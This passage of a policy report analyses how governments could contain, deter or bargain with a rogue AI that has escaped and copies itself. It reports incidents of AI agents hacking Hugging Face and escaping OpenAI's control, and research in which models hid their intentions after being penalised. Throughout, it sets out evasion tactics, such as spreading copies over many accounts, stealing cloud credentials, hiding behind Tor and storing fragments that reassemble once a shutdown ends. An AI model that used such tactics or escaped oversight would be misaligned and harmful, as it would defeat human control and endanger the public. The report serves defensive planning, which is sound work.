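| The host can't remove the copies and hasn't agreed to foreign help | No, because it has broken no duty | Possible |
| The host knows about the copies, could remove them and refuses | Possible, if the duty to prevent harm is binding and covers an AI | Possible |
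| Nobody knows who launched the AI | No, unless the host has broken a duty of its own | Possible |

The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether necessity ever permits the use of force. It is also unclear whether necessity allows a technically advanced country to carry out the operation for a victim that lacks the skill.

Self-defence might not fill the gap. It permits force against an armed attack, and an attack that killed 26 people might count as one. But lawyers still disagree about whether it covers attacks by groups with no link to a state, and an AI with no human members would be a harder case.

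*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a critique of the Tallinn Manual's rule on necessity, warns that states could use a plea of necessity as a pretext for interfering with foreign networks, and that the risk of escalation is high. An ownerless AI would increase that risk. If American military hackers entered Chinese data centres and said they were hunting an AI, Chinese officials might have no quick way to check. Germany accepts that a state may act before it knows the origin of an attack, but says it should still try to find out so that it can justify what it did. A government could therefore start deleting copies of the AI before it knew where they came from, but it would still need evidence of their origin to justify doing so.

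### Three last resorts

One of the people behind the RAND exercise also examined which options might remain if an AI had spread worldwide and threatened the survival of the US government or humanity. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) chose three because the United States might be able to carry them out alone, quickly and with global effect. None of them requires an adversary who can be held accountable. Vermeer left out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI.

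**An electromagnetic pulse** from nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground could damage electronics over a wide area. Its electric field could peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy the small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field to about a tenth, and the induced voltage to about 50 volts. Large computing centres may be well shielded in this way, but power lines are long and exposed.

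Each detonation would produce a field above 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. A tenth of the world's land is about 15 million square kilometres, so covering that would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The detonations would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. They could do enormous damage to electricity supplies, which people might need to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that they may not be viable, and that cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was.

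**Shutting down the internet** would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

The first would use the system that networks use to exchange routes for traffic. If the largest networks, which form the internet's backbone, all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller ones.

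A government could instead target the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses. Of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine have headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep many names working at first, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses it needed would cope with this much more easily than people would.

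The third method is physical disconnection. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks nobody could cut them all quickly enough to help, though disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private connections and satellites would remain.

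All three methods would disrupt banking, industry and public safety, and could at best contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet. The legal case would also be difficult. The Dutch government cites the loss of virtually the entire internet as an emergency that might justify a plea of necessity, but here the government making the plea would be causing that loss for everyone else.

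**Specialised AI** might do less damage. One version, which Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist called "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. It could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could hijack.

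Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. They would need strong hacking skills. Eight months later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI can have such skills. The tools would also need to stay under human control, which looks harder. OpenAI lost control of those agents during a test, and a hunter AI with tighter restrictions might lose to an unrestricted rogue. A built-in off switch would help people stop the hunter, but the rogue might find the switch and use it first.

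Even without an adversary to hold responsible, these options would depend on how people in other countries responded. Other nuclear governments would have to believe the American explanation for the detonations, and foreign network operators would have to obey an order to disconnect. A hunter AI would enter computers in many countries, whose governments might treat it as another attack.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, so it is very important to prevent that spread. Planning with other governments beforehand would allow quick local and national responses, which would do less damage than a global measure. Such plans need to specify when to use them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should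 trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of enough resources before anyone detected the danger.

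## Whether threats or offers could work on the AI itself

The measures Vermeer compared all act on machines or networks. A government could also try to change the AI's choices with threats or offers. Under Schelling's conditions for deterrence, a threat can deter any agent, human or not, that prefers some outcomes to others, understands and believes the threat, and expects to be spared if it complies.

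Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents can respond to incentives whether or not they are conscious. A competent agent will avoid doing things that bring on a sanction if the sanction would set back its goal. In this sense an AI "values" computing power if it reliably acts to get and keep it.

Dugan takes the opposite view in *What The White House Cyber Strategy Misses*, a 2026 opinion piece, arguing that governments can stop, sanction or kill a bad actor, but the replicating agents that person released will keep going and feel neither pain nor fear. This is true of Conficker, which could not have read a threat. The argument is less convincing for an AI that makes plans, because such an AI can compare consequences without fearing them.

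A better reason for pessimism is that a rogue AI may have little to lose. States rarely do all the damage they could online, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because the damage might spread to their own interests. A rogue AI has no population or economy to protect. If its goal is to acquire resources whatever the consequences, it may not hold back where a state would.

### What an AI could lose

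Arbel and colleagues point out that almost any goal requires money, energy and, above all, computing power. Defenders can cut off some of these resources by taking down servers and getting exchanges to refuse the AI's cryptocurrency.

Developers have more options. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes lowering an agent's score, restricting its access and excluding it from a network, with harsher treatment for repeat offences. But only someone who controls the agent or the network it uses can impose these sanctions.

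Losing its computers may also not matter to an AI that has already achieved its goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. If an agent's only goal is to pass the test, deleting it afterwards does not set back that goal.

An AI with spare copies loses less when one is removed. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of finding any given copy. If there is only one, they have a 90% chance of removing the AI completely. If there are ten and each search is independent, the chance of finding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice, one discovery might expose the rest, as a single address did for PlugX, but a careful AI would try to avoid such a link.

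A sanction also has to target the right AI. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's incidents, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Arbel and colleagues warn that penalising one agent will not deter another with different goals. This matters less if the agents are copies that share a goal, because losing any of them then sets back that goal.

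### Getting the threat across

The agents in the RAND exercise did not communicate, but a government can send a threat without getting an answer. It could publish one where the AI is likely to look, or leave a message on machines the AI uses.

An AI that understands a threat may still respond to it badly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated AI merchants that lost reputation when customers complained. The system forgave a small amount of lying, and one merchant was instructed to exploit this, but it misjudged the limit and lied far more than was in its interest. Harm to customers was 0.24 to 0.35 on the study's scale under a rule that penalised every excess complaint, and 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that acted only when complaints crossed a threshold. An AI may therefore respond better to frequent, graduated penalties than to the threat of one distant, catastrophic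 penalty, but a government hunting hidden copies can seldom penalise them in this way.

The AI must also believe the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), an experiment on how AI agents handle threats, includes instructions that use threatening an immortal being with death as an example of an empty threat. A threat to delete an AI with well-hidden backups may be nearly as empty.

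Defenders can show that they are able to delete an AI's copies by deleting a few, but it is much harder to show that they would stop if the AI complied. Sinkholes and fake criminal websites work by deceiving intruders, and developers routinely test AI systems in invented situations. An AI that knew this might think an offer to spare it was another trick. If AIs were made more responsive to threats, criminals could threaten them too.

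### How agents have responded so far

Lemieux and Abouzeid found no sign in the 2026 incidents that the agents anticipated punishment. Developers, their partners and victims bore the consequences. But nobody seems to have threatened the agents, so the incidents can't show how they would have responded to a threat.

The agents did respond to information about what was allowed. One Claude model stopped after receiving a cue that its target was unauthorised. In the OpenAI case, a hesitating agent went ahead after another agent said that authorisation had arrived. Such cues probably work because developers train models to follow rules, so they might have little effect on an AI that had stopped following rules.

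Penalties can also teach an AI to hide what it is doing. In an experiment cited by Lemieux and Abouzeid, Baker and colleagues penalised models for writing down bad intentions in their reasoning. The models learned to hide the intentions and kept misbehaving. Some human offenders similarly change how they offend instead of stopping, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. If governments hunted only the AIs that attacked openly, AIs might attack more quietly.

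AI agents do not use punishment on each other as people do, either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a game in which AI agents paid into a common pot and could then pay to penalise one another. Agents that contributed more tended to be punished more, which defeats the purpose of punishment. Agents punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish others in the next. This is weak evidence about threats from a government, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about people apply to AI agents.

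Punishment can still work on a population of AIs that understand nothing about it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that leave a share x of resources to humans, in competition with misaligned variants that leave nothing. Monitors catch a variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The variants spread if

σ × q < x

Suppose x is 10%, q is 40% and σ is 50%. The variants then lose 20% on average, which is more than the 10% they save by leaving humans nothing, so they die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as the variants spread. With these invented figures, once variants make up more than half of the population, their average loss falls below 10% and they take over.

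### If deletion comes either way

The last condition for deterrence is the hardest for a government to meet, because the government will usually want to delete every copy of a rogue AI. Suppose an AI with ten hidden copies is considering an attack on a power company. The numbers here are invented. The attack would gain it computing power worth 20 units towards its goal, and losing every copy would set it back 100 units. The authorities have a 35% chance of finding all ten copies, and they search equally hard whether or not the AI attacks.

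| What the AI expects | Result if it attacks | Result if it holds back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of every copy found | 20 − 35 = −15 | −35 | Attack |
| The same, but losing all copies costs 1,000 | 20 − 350 = −330 | −350 | Attack |
| A promise to spare it if it holds back, which it fully believes | −15 | 0 | Hold back |
| The same promise, with a 50% chance that the authorities keep it | −15 | −17.5 | Attack |

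Making deletion ten times as bad for the AI doesn't change its choice, because it faces the same risk of deletion whether or not it holds back. The promise works by lowering the risk if it does hold back. Here the AI must think there is at least a 57% chance that the authorities will keep their word. If it had only one copy and the authorities had a 90% chance of finding it, 22% would be enough.

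An attack might also reveal the AI. If attacking raised the chance of losing every copy from 35% to 60%, the AI would do better to stay quiet even without a promise, but only until it found a way to attack unnoticed.

### What a promise would cost

Suppose the attack does $1 billion of damage, and any copies that survive the hunt do another $10 billion. If there is a 65% chance that some survive, a policy of deleting everything costs $7.5 billion on average (1 + 0.65 × 10). A spared AI does no damage if it keeps the bargain, and $20 billion if it breaks it after having time to prepare. Sparing it therefore costs less on average only if the chance of betrayal is below 37.5%. If there were one copy and a 90% chance of finding it, deletion would cost only $2 billion on average, and that threshold would fall to 10%.

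The harder the AI is to delete, the more attractive a bargain is to the authorities, and the more convincing their promise has to be. The promise would also have to bind people who never agreed to it. If the United States promised to spare an AI, China could still delete it, and so could any company that found a copy on its servers.

Automated defences would make matters worse. Lonergan notes that handing military decisions to AI can undermine reassurance if those decisions are hard to reverse, and a government that had released a hunter AI might not be able to call it off.

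The AI would also have trouble making credible promises. It could reveal nine copies of itself and hide a tenth, and it has no obvious way to prove that no hidden copy exists. A more cautious government might offer to keep one copy in a sealed data centre and delete the rest. That would be safer for people, and an AI that cared about continuing to exist might accept, but one that wanted to change the outside world would gain little.

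### Legal rights as an incentive

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept that threats add nothing when an AI already expects humans to destroy it. They propose giving capable AIs something to lose. In their game-theory model, humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

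A right not to be deleted would help only under some assumptions. In one version of the game, humans keep 3,500 from the AI's work, the AI gets 1,500, and neither would do better by acting differently. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000. Humans would also have a reason to break their promise not to delete the AI, especially if they expected AIs to become more powerful later.

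Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A court could enforce a trade of computing time for a vaccine design, but not an agreement not to destroy humanity, because there might be no court left after a breach. In their example, each such trade is worth 3 units to each side, so about 1,700 trades would be worth more to the AI than an unopposed attack, if it values later gains as much as early ones. Trade would have to continue for a long time, and each side would still attack if it expected the other to.

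Once an AI had property and customers, a court could fine it or bar it from a market, with small penalties for small offences. Governments could also attach duties to the AI's rights, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much an offence helped the AI gain power, because an early offence might do no immediate harm.

They acknowledge the plan has limits. An AI that could defeat humanity with little loss to itself would have no need to trade. An AI short of chips could still find it worthwhile to hire people, but one short of energy might want the energy people need to live. They would not give AIs a right to reproduce, since large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the balance. Rights could also let an AI grow rich and attack later from a stronger position, but they think rights would reduce the danger more often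 than increase it.

The proposal is much better suited to AIs that have not yet attacked anyone. Granting property rights to a rogue AI in return for ending an attack would reward the attack, and other AIs could learn from the example.

Arbel and colleagues suggest a company run by AIs, with its own assets and a digital certificate for every official act. Courts would then know whose assets to take when something went wrong. But the company must have identifiable human owners, so an AI that nobody owns would not qualify. The scheme might still hinder such an AI if cloud providers refused customers without a certificate, though it would do little to stop the AI from running on stolen computers.

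### Deals before an escape

A company could offer an AI a deal while it is still on the company's machines. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking control themselves. The company would reward such an AI for revealing its misalignment, stopping its sabotage of safety research and reporting security flaws. An AI that had found a way out of its data centre might then report the flaw instead of using it.

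An AI cannot sign a contract, so the payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented its interests. They would hold most of the money until people could check whether the AI had kept its word. Redwood Research expects a powerful AI with large ambitions to ignore such an offer, but a weaker one, knowing a newer model will soon replace it, has fewer alternatives.

The main difficulty is again getting the AI to believe the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* says that AIs are vulnerable because people have so much control over them. The company can alter what an AI sees, and the AI may not remember the negotiation. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules to help models trust a company's honest offers. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that both sides can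 complete and check soon, which seems sensible because they require less trust. These are still proposals, and none shows that an escaped AI would negotiate.

### Deterrence without blame

A government can deter anything that changes its behaviour to avoid an expected loss. An AI might therefore respond to the threat of losing its servers, even though no court could try it. Holding it accountable in court would also require it to have legal standing, so that it could own property and answer a claim, and a criminal conviction would normally require grounds for blaming it. Deserving blame doesn't make someone deterrable, since a hacker who has died may deserve blame but can't respond to a threat.

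Lemieux and Abouzeid say people can trace actions to an AI and correct it without blaming it. They put the duty to prevent harm on developers, operators and the businesses whose systems an AI uses, because the AI did not create the conditions that produced its behaviour. If its developer and operator are gone, only those businesses are left to carry that duty. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that being able to stop an intruder does not by itself give a victim a legal duty to do so.

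The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would give an AI legal standing without settling whether it deserved blame. Their plan does not depend on that question, since a fine could change the AI's behaviour either way.

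## Each response applied to an AI with no owner

The earlier cases show which step of each response depends on someone who can be held accountable, and therefore which parts would still work against a rogue AI that nobody owns.

| Lever | Where it needs someone accountable | Case that shows it | What remains against an unowned rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | At every step | The Chinese officers charged in 2014 | Charges against people who knowingly help the AI |
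| Sanctions designation | Identifying an owner, then getting businesses to obey | Tornado Cash | Orders to refuse the AI's money, probably under a new law |
| Public attribution | Naming a culprit who cares about blame | NotPetya | Warnings to defenders, cleared suspects, a coalition |
| Diplomatic pressure | At every step | The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi | Pressure on states where copies are running |
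| Deterrence by punishment | Changing later behaviour | LockBit's affiliates, who left once police had their records | Little against the AI, much more against companies and states |
| Deterrence by denial | Nowhere, if the defence holds | Hugging Face cutting off OpenAI's agents | Nearly all of the protection, whether or not it discourages the AI |
| Technical disruption | Reaching machines that belong to others | The removal of PlugX, country by country | Most of it, though the AI may rebuild |
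| Infrastructure seizure | Reaching a company that obeys the court | Microsoft's action against TrickBot | Most of it where the AI rents machines, less where it steals them |
| Persistent engagement | Tacit bargaining, and sometimes the legal mandate | Cyber Command's reported strikes on TrickBot | Obstruction without the bargaining |

Even disruption can depend on how the law defines its target. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which approved companies, under government control, would spy on and disrupt foreign cybercriminals. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against American interests and are not part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. If the intelligence agencies cannot show a link to a government, officials are to assume there is none. That assumption would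 help against an intruder of unknown origin. But the programme may not cover an AI that nobody owns, because such an AI may not count as a group, or as foreign if it runs on American servers.

### What an AI needs to keep running

Disruption would first target the computing power an AI runs on. It could also target the money that pays for the chips, any outside model the AI uses, and the network links between its parts.

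An AI could rent computing power or steal it. Large cloud companies have the most to rent, but they check customers and watch for fraud. Some online marketplaces rent out chips for cryptocurrency and check customers less, but they have far fewer chips. One marketplace advertises a few hundred powerful chips. If each copy of the AI needed ten chips, 500 chips would run only 50 copies.

A skilled hacker may do better to steal computing power than to pay for it. A stolen password for a company's cloud account can give access to powerful machines without leaving a payment trail, though a sudden jump in use may alert the provider.

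The hacked routers in botnets like Volt Typhoon's could not hold a large model. The files for one can take up 800 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times as much as WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread worldwide in 2017. But an AI could put a small program on each router and direct it from a model running elsewhere. Cleaning the routers would then cut off the AI's access to victims' networks without affecting the model. If anyone can download the model, the AI could also hide just a few megabytes of its own software and notes, then download the model again later.

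The AI's money would be harder for governments to reach. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an AI has no personal identity to show a bank, so it would have to buy computing power from services that accept cryptocurrency. It could create a wallet without identifying itself and fill it through theft, fraud or lawful work. It could also ask people for money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot run as a kind of performance art.

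An AI might also use a company's model over the internet for tasks too hard for its own model. The company can stop this by closing the account. In 2025, Anthropic took about ten days to detect an apparently Chinese spying campaign that was using Claude, and then banned the accounts. Closing accounts would not affect an AI that relied entirely on its own copy of a model.

### Making customers identify themselves

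Cloud companies mostly check that a customer can pay, and may ask a business for its tax number. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which AI models rented servers and wrote self-spreading programs but struggled with identity checks. Newer models are much more capable. An AI could also use a stolen identity, forge documents or pay someone to open the account.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce, notes that banks' customer checks and money-laundering controls assume a human account holder. When an AI controls the account, it is unclear who the customer is.

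*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a set of checks called Know Your Agent. A business would ask which legal person stands behind an agent, what the agent can do and how much it may spend. It would also ask for evidence linking the agent's actions to someone's instructions, and who could stop the agent if something went wrong. An AI that nobody owns would fail two of these checks if it answered honestly, because it could not name a legal person behind it or anyone who could stop it.

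Such checks would make identification much easier for governments, because an AI would have to prove that somebody was responsible for it before governments had to find it and prove what it was. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring agents to show a credential whenever they want computing power, payment or data from a participating business. The more businesses took part, the less an unregistered AI could obtain. The paper recommends requiring registration from the start, because unregistered agents that copy themselves increase the number outside the system. It acknowledges that credentials would not stop an AI from breaking into a device. They would also inconvenience people running harmless agents, who might then look for businesses that did not require them.

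### Suspending accounts, blocking traffic and cutting power

A provider can suspend an account on early suspicion because doing so takes little effort and is easy to reverse. It can also slow down the customer's chips while it investigates. An AI might respond by spreading its work over hundreds of accounts and replacing them as they close.

Internet providers can discard all traffic to a particular address, which could cut off the programs on hacked devices from the model directing them. But providers have to recognise the traffic first, and an AI could keep changing what its traffic looks like. Even then, a program that can make its own decisions might carry on without a connection.

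Tor, a volunteer network that passes traffic through several relays, can hide a server's address. Investigators sometimes uncover the address by running many relays. One researcher estimates that spending about $80,000 a month would give a 90% chance of locating a chosen server within a month. A government could afford that, but the AI might have moved by then.

Cutting the power to a data centre is harder for an AI to sabotage than a shutdown command sent over a network, but it also stops every other customer's work. To find the right data centre, officials would have to distinguish the AI from ordinary AI workloads and trace it to particular machines, then act before it moved. If it had hidden in systems that a hospital needed, they might not dare to cut the power.

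Decoy computers could help with the search. In one experiment, attackers driven by language models spent about 90% of their commands on decoys, though a more careful AI may be harder to fool.

Finding and containing the AI would still not remove it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that if officials restore networks and data centres too early, they would undo nearly all their progress. In one imagined example, an AI has stored pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them when reports suggest that the shutdown is ending. Leaving the networks off or replacing the equipment would prevent this, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either unless the damage were extreme.

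### How fast defenders would have to work

A simple calculation shows why one large takedown may not be enough. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how fast a rogue AI would spread. Suppose the number of copies, N, grows by a fraction g each week and defenders then remove a fraction f. At the end of the week there are

N × (1 + g) × (1 − f)

copies. That is fewer than before only if

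f > g / (1 + g)

If the number of copies grows by 25% a week, defenders have to remove more than 20% every week (0.25 ÷ 1.25) to reduce it. Microsoft disabled 94% of TrickBot's servers in 2020. If defenders removed the same share of the copies all at once and then stopped, the remaining 6% would have to grow almost 17-fold to make up the loss, which would take about 13 weeks.

| Weekly growth | Weekly removal that holds numbers steady | Time to undo a single 94% removal |
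|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 30 weeks |
| 25% | 20% | 13 weeks |
| 50% | 33% | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 50% | 4 weeks |

Steady removal works better. If the population grows 25% a week, defenders who remove 30% every week shrink it by 12.5% a week. They would need about 69 weeks to reduce 10,000 copies to one, or 48 if they began with a 94% takedown.

Whether they could keep up such a rate depends on where the copies are. Hosting companies disabled some of TrickBot's servers within hours, but Conficker infections in the median country fell by less than 1% a week.

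The calculation assumes that growth is constant, that all copies are equally easy to find and that no new ones escape from elsewhere. Above all, it assumes that the AI does not adapt.

Removal can favour the copies that are hardest to find, even if none of them learns anything. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this to drugs that kill susceptible microbes and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose an AI has 900 copies in rented cloud accounts, where defenders remove 40% a week, and 100 on hacked machines, where they remove only 10%. Both groups grow by 25% a week before each removal. The total falls from 1,000 to about 350 in eight weeks, which would look like success. But the copies on hacked machines increase throughout, and by week 20 the total is above 1,000 again. An AI that noticed which copies were surviving could move the others to similar machines and recover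 sooner.

New escapes can also keep the population from dying out. If defenders remove 30% of the copies each week but another 100 get loose, the population levels off at 800. Cadotte shows that the number of escaped copies can grow without limit if the population they escape from keeps expanding, even though each escaped line eventually dies out.

Growth may also depend on how many copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents. The population grows when

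κ × p(N) > μ

where p(N) is the chance that N agents succeed together, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ is the fraction lost in the same period. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need a 20% success rate to replace their losses. Larger groups do better, and above about 463 agents the population grows.

With those figures, a single takedown that removed 94% of the agents could finish a population of 5,000, because the 300 left would be too few to keep their numbers up. The same takedown would leave 600 agents out of 10,000, enough to recover. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. If they are right about the mechanism, though, it is a strong reason to act early, and it makes small tests less reassuring. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on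 a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents.

### Pressing the companies an AI depends on

Companies control most of the machines, accounts and networks that disruption would target, and governments can use older legal tools on those companies. Courts can order them to close accounts, and regulators can fine them for failing to check customers.

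Deterrence is also much simpler here. Suppose a hosting company would earn $50,000 from a customer who refuses to give a name. If serving that customer carries a 10% chance of a $2 million fine, the expected penalty is $200,000, so the company should turn the customer away. The company is also much easier to catch than a ransomware affiliate.

Governments have stronger measures against a company that refuses to cooperate. They can sanction a marketplace that rents chips to anyone, or charge managers who knowingly serve the AI. Such a business owns property, so sanctioning it would avoid the problem that defeated the Tornado Cash sanctions. But customers may ignore the sanctions, as Garantex's did, and some decentralised marketplaces have no single operator to punish. Larger marketplaces are more likely to comply because they have more to lose, and their compliance matters more because they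 have more chips.

An AI that tried to avoid these companies by building its own data centre would need people to buy the chips, install them and keep the power on. Police could arrest these helpers or persuade them to inform, and some helpers might steal the chips. Governments could also require chipmakers to add location checks, or licences that stop a chip from working fully unless renewed. Current methods can place a chip only within a general region, so investigators would need other clues, such as unusual electricity use.

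### Making developers responsible before an escape

Governments have the most influence over an AI's maker while the AI is still on the maker's computers. They could, for example, require a limit on how much data leaves a data centre each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, an AI would need 80 days to copy out an 800-gigabyte model, which would give staff time to notice. The limit would not help with a model that its maker had already released for anyone to download.

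Liability could give companies a reason to take such precautions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the acts of escaped copies are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, even when nobody can shut the copies down. Courts would have to decide whether that organisation must pay. A judgment against it could compensate victims, though it would not remove any copies. It might also make other developers more careful, which would mean fewer new escapes. If a company might dissolve before anyone could sue it, governments could require it to provide insurance or a deposit before deploying the AI.

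Makers could also help with removal. A company that still has the model can let defenders study it for weaknesses, and may have built in a way to disable it. If the model is freely downloadable, defenders can study it without the maker once they know which model it is.

### States that might shelter an AI

An AI could also look for a place where nobody would enforce these rules. If a state knowingly sheltered it, other governments could threaten that state's officials, trade and territory.

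Weak states seem more likely than strong ones to shelter an AI. An AI could offer a corrupt official or a militia a share of its money in return for a building, electricity and protection from the police. Militias in Myanmar already shelter online scam centres on similar terms. If one official refused, the AI could approach another, or an armed group outside the government's control.

A strong state hostile to the United States might want the AI's hacking skills, and could offer it chips, legal cover and even military protection. But the AI might turn on its host, and other countries might threaten a government that protected it. A major power might prefer to seize control of the AI rather than bargain with it. North Korea is the most plausible host despite these risks, because it is already isolated and pays for weapons with stolen cryptocurrency.

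All this is speculative. The AI would need to be a very good negotiator, and would probably have to pose as a human criminal group, since few officials would trust a rogue AI. It would also have to stop its host from copying or reprogramming it.

Strong and weak host governments call for different kinds of pressure. A strong government can turn off the machines if it wants to, so other governments can use threats and offers to persuade it. A weak one may agree to act but be unable to get past the militia guarding the building. Money, technicians and police support would be more useful there, along with sanctions or charges against the militia's leaders. Those leaders may still prefer the AI's payments, so other governments might have to offer them a better deal.

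### Two outlooks

In the more hopeful outlook, constant pressure keeps a rogue AI's numbers down, much as policing limits cybercrime without ending it. Copies keep appearing on badly protected machines, and defenders keep removing them. Early rogue AIs might need little suppression, because they may fail to get enough money or computing power to keep running. An AI's goals could also drift as it ran, which might make it less dangerous or more so. Governments would have to pay for this work indefinitely, since they could rarely be sure they had found the last copy.

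In the other outlook, the AI grows faster than defenders can remove it. Training a strong model from scratch currently takes resources that few organisations have. If an AI learned to improve itself with fewer resources, it could use its new skills to take over more computers, then use those computers to improve further. It would grow faster and become harder to remove. Defenders who removed 30% of its copies a week could contain weekly growth of 25% but not 50%. The AI could also keep pace with removal from a safe base in a state that harboured it, by sending out new copies as fast as defenders elsewhere deleted the old ones.

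The first outlook seems more likely for early systems, but the change to the second might come with little warning. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely harmful from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that preparation can keep some cases from becoming impossible. One such preparation is to give power plants a physical shutdown system that only people can operate. Gruetzemacher also recommends protecting food and medicine supplies against a shutdown, since officials are more likely to order one if they expect the harm to be manageable.

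Large AI companies could use the same advances in learning and would have far more chips and no need to hide, so their defensive systems might keep up with the rogue AI. But they would have to make sure those systems were safe before releasing them, which could take longer than the rogue AI needed to spread.
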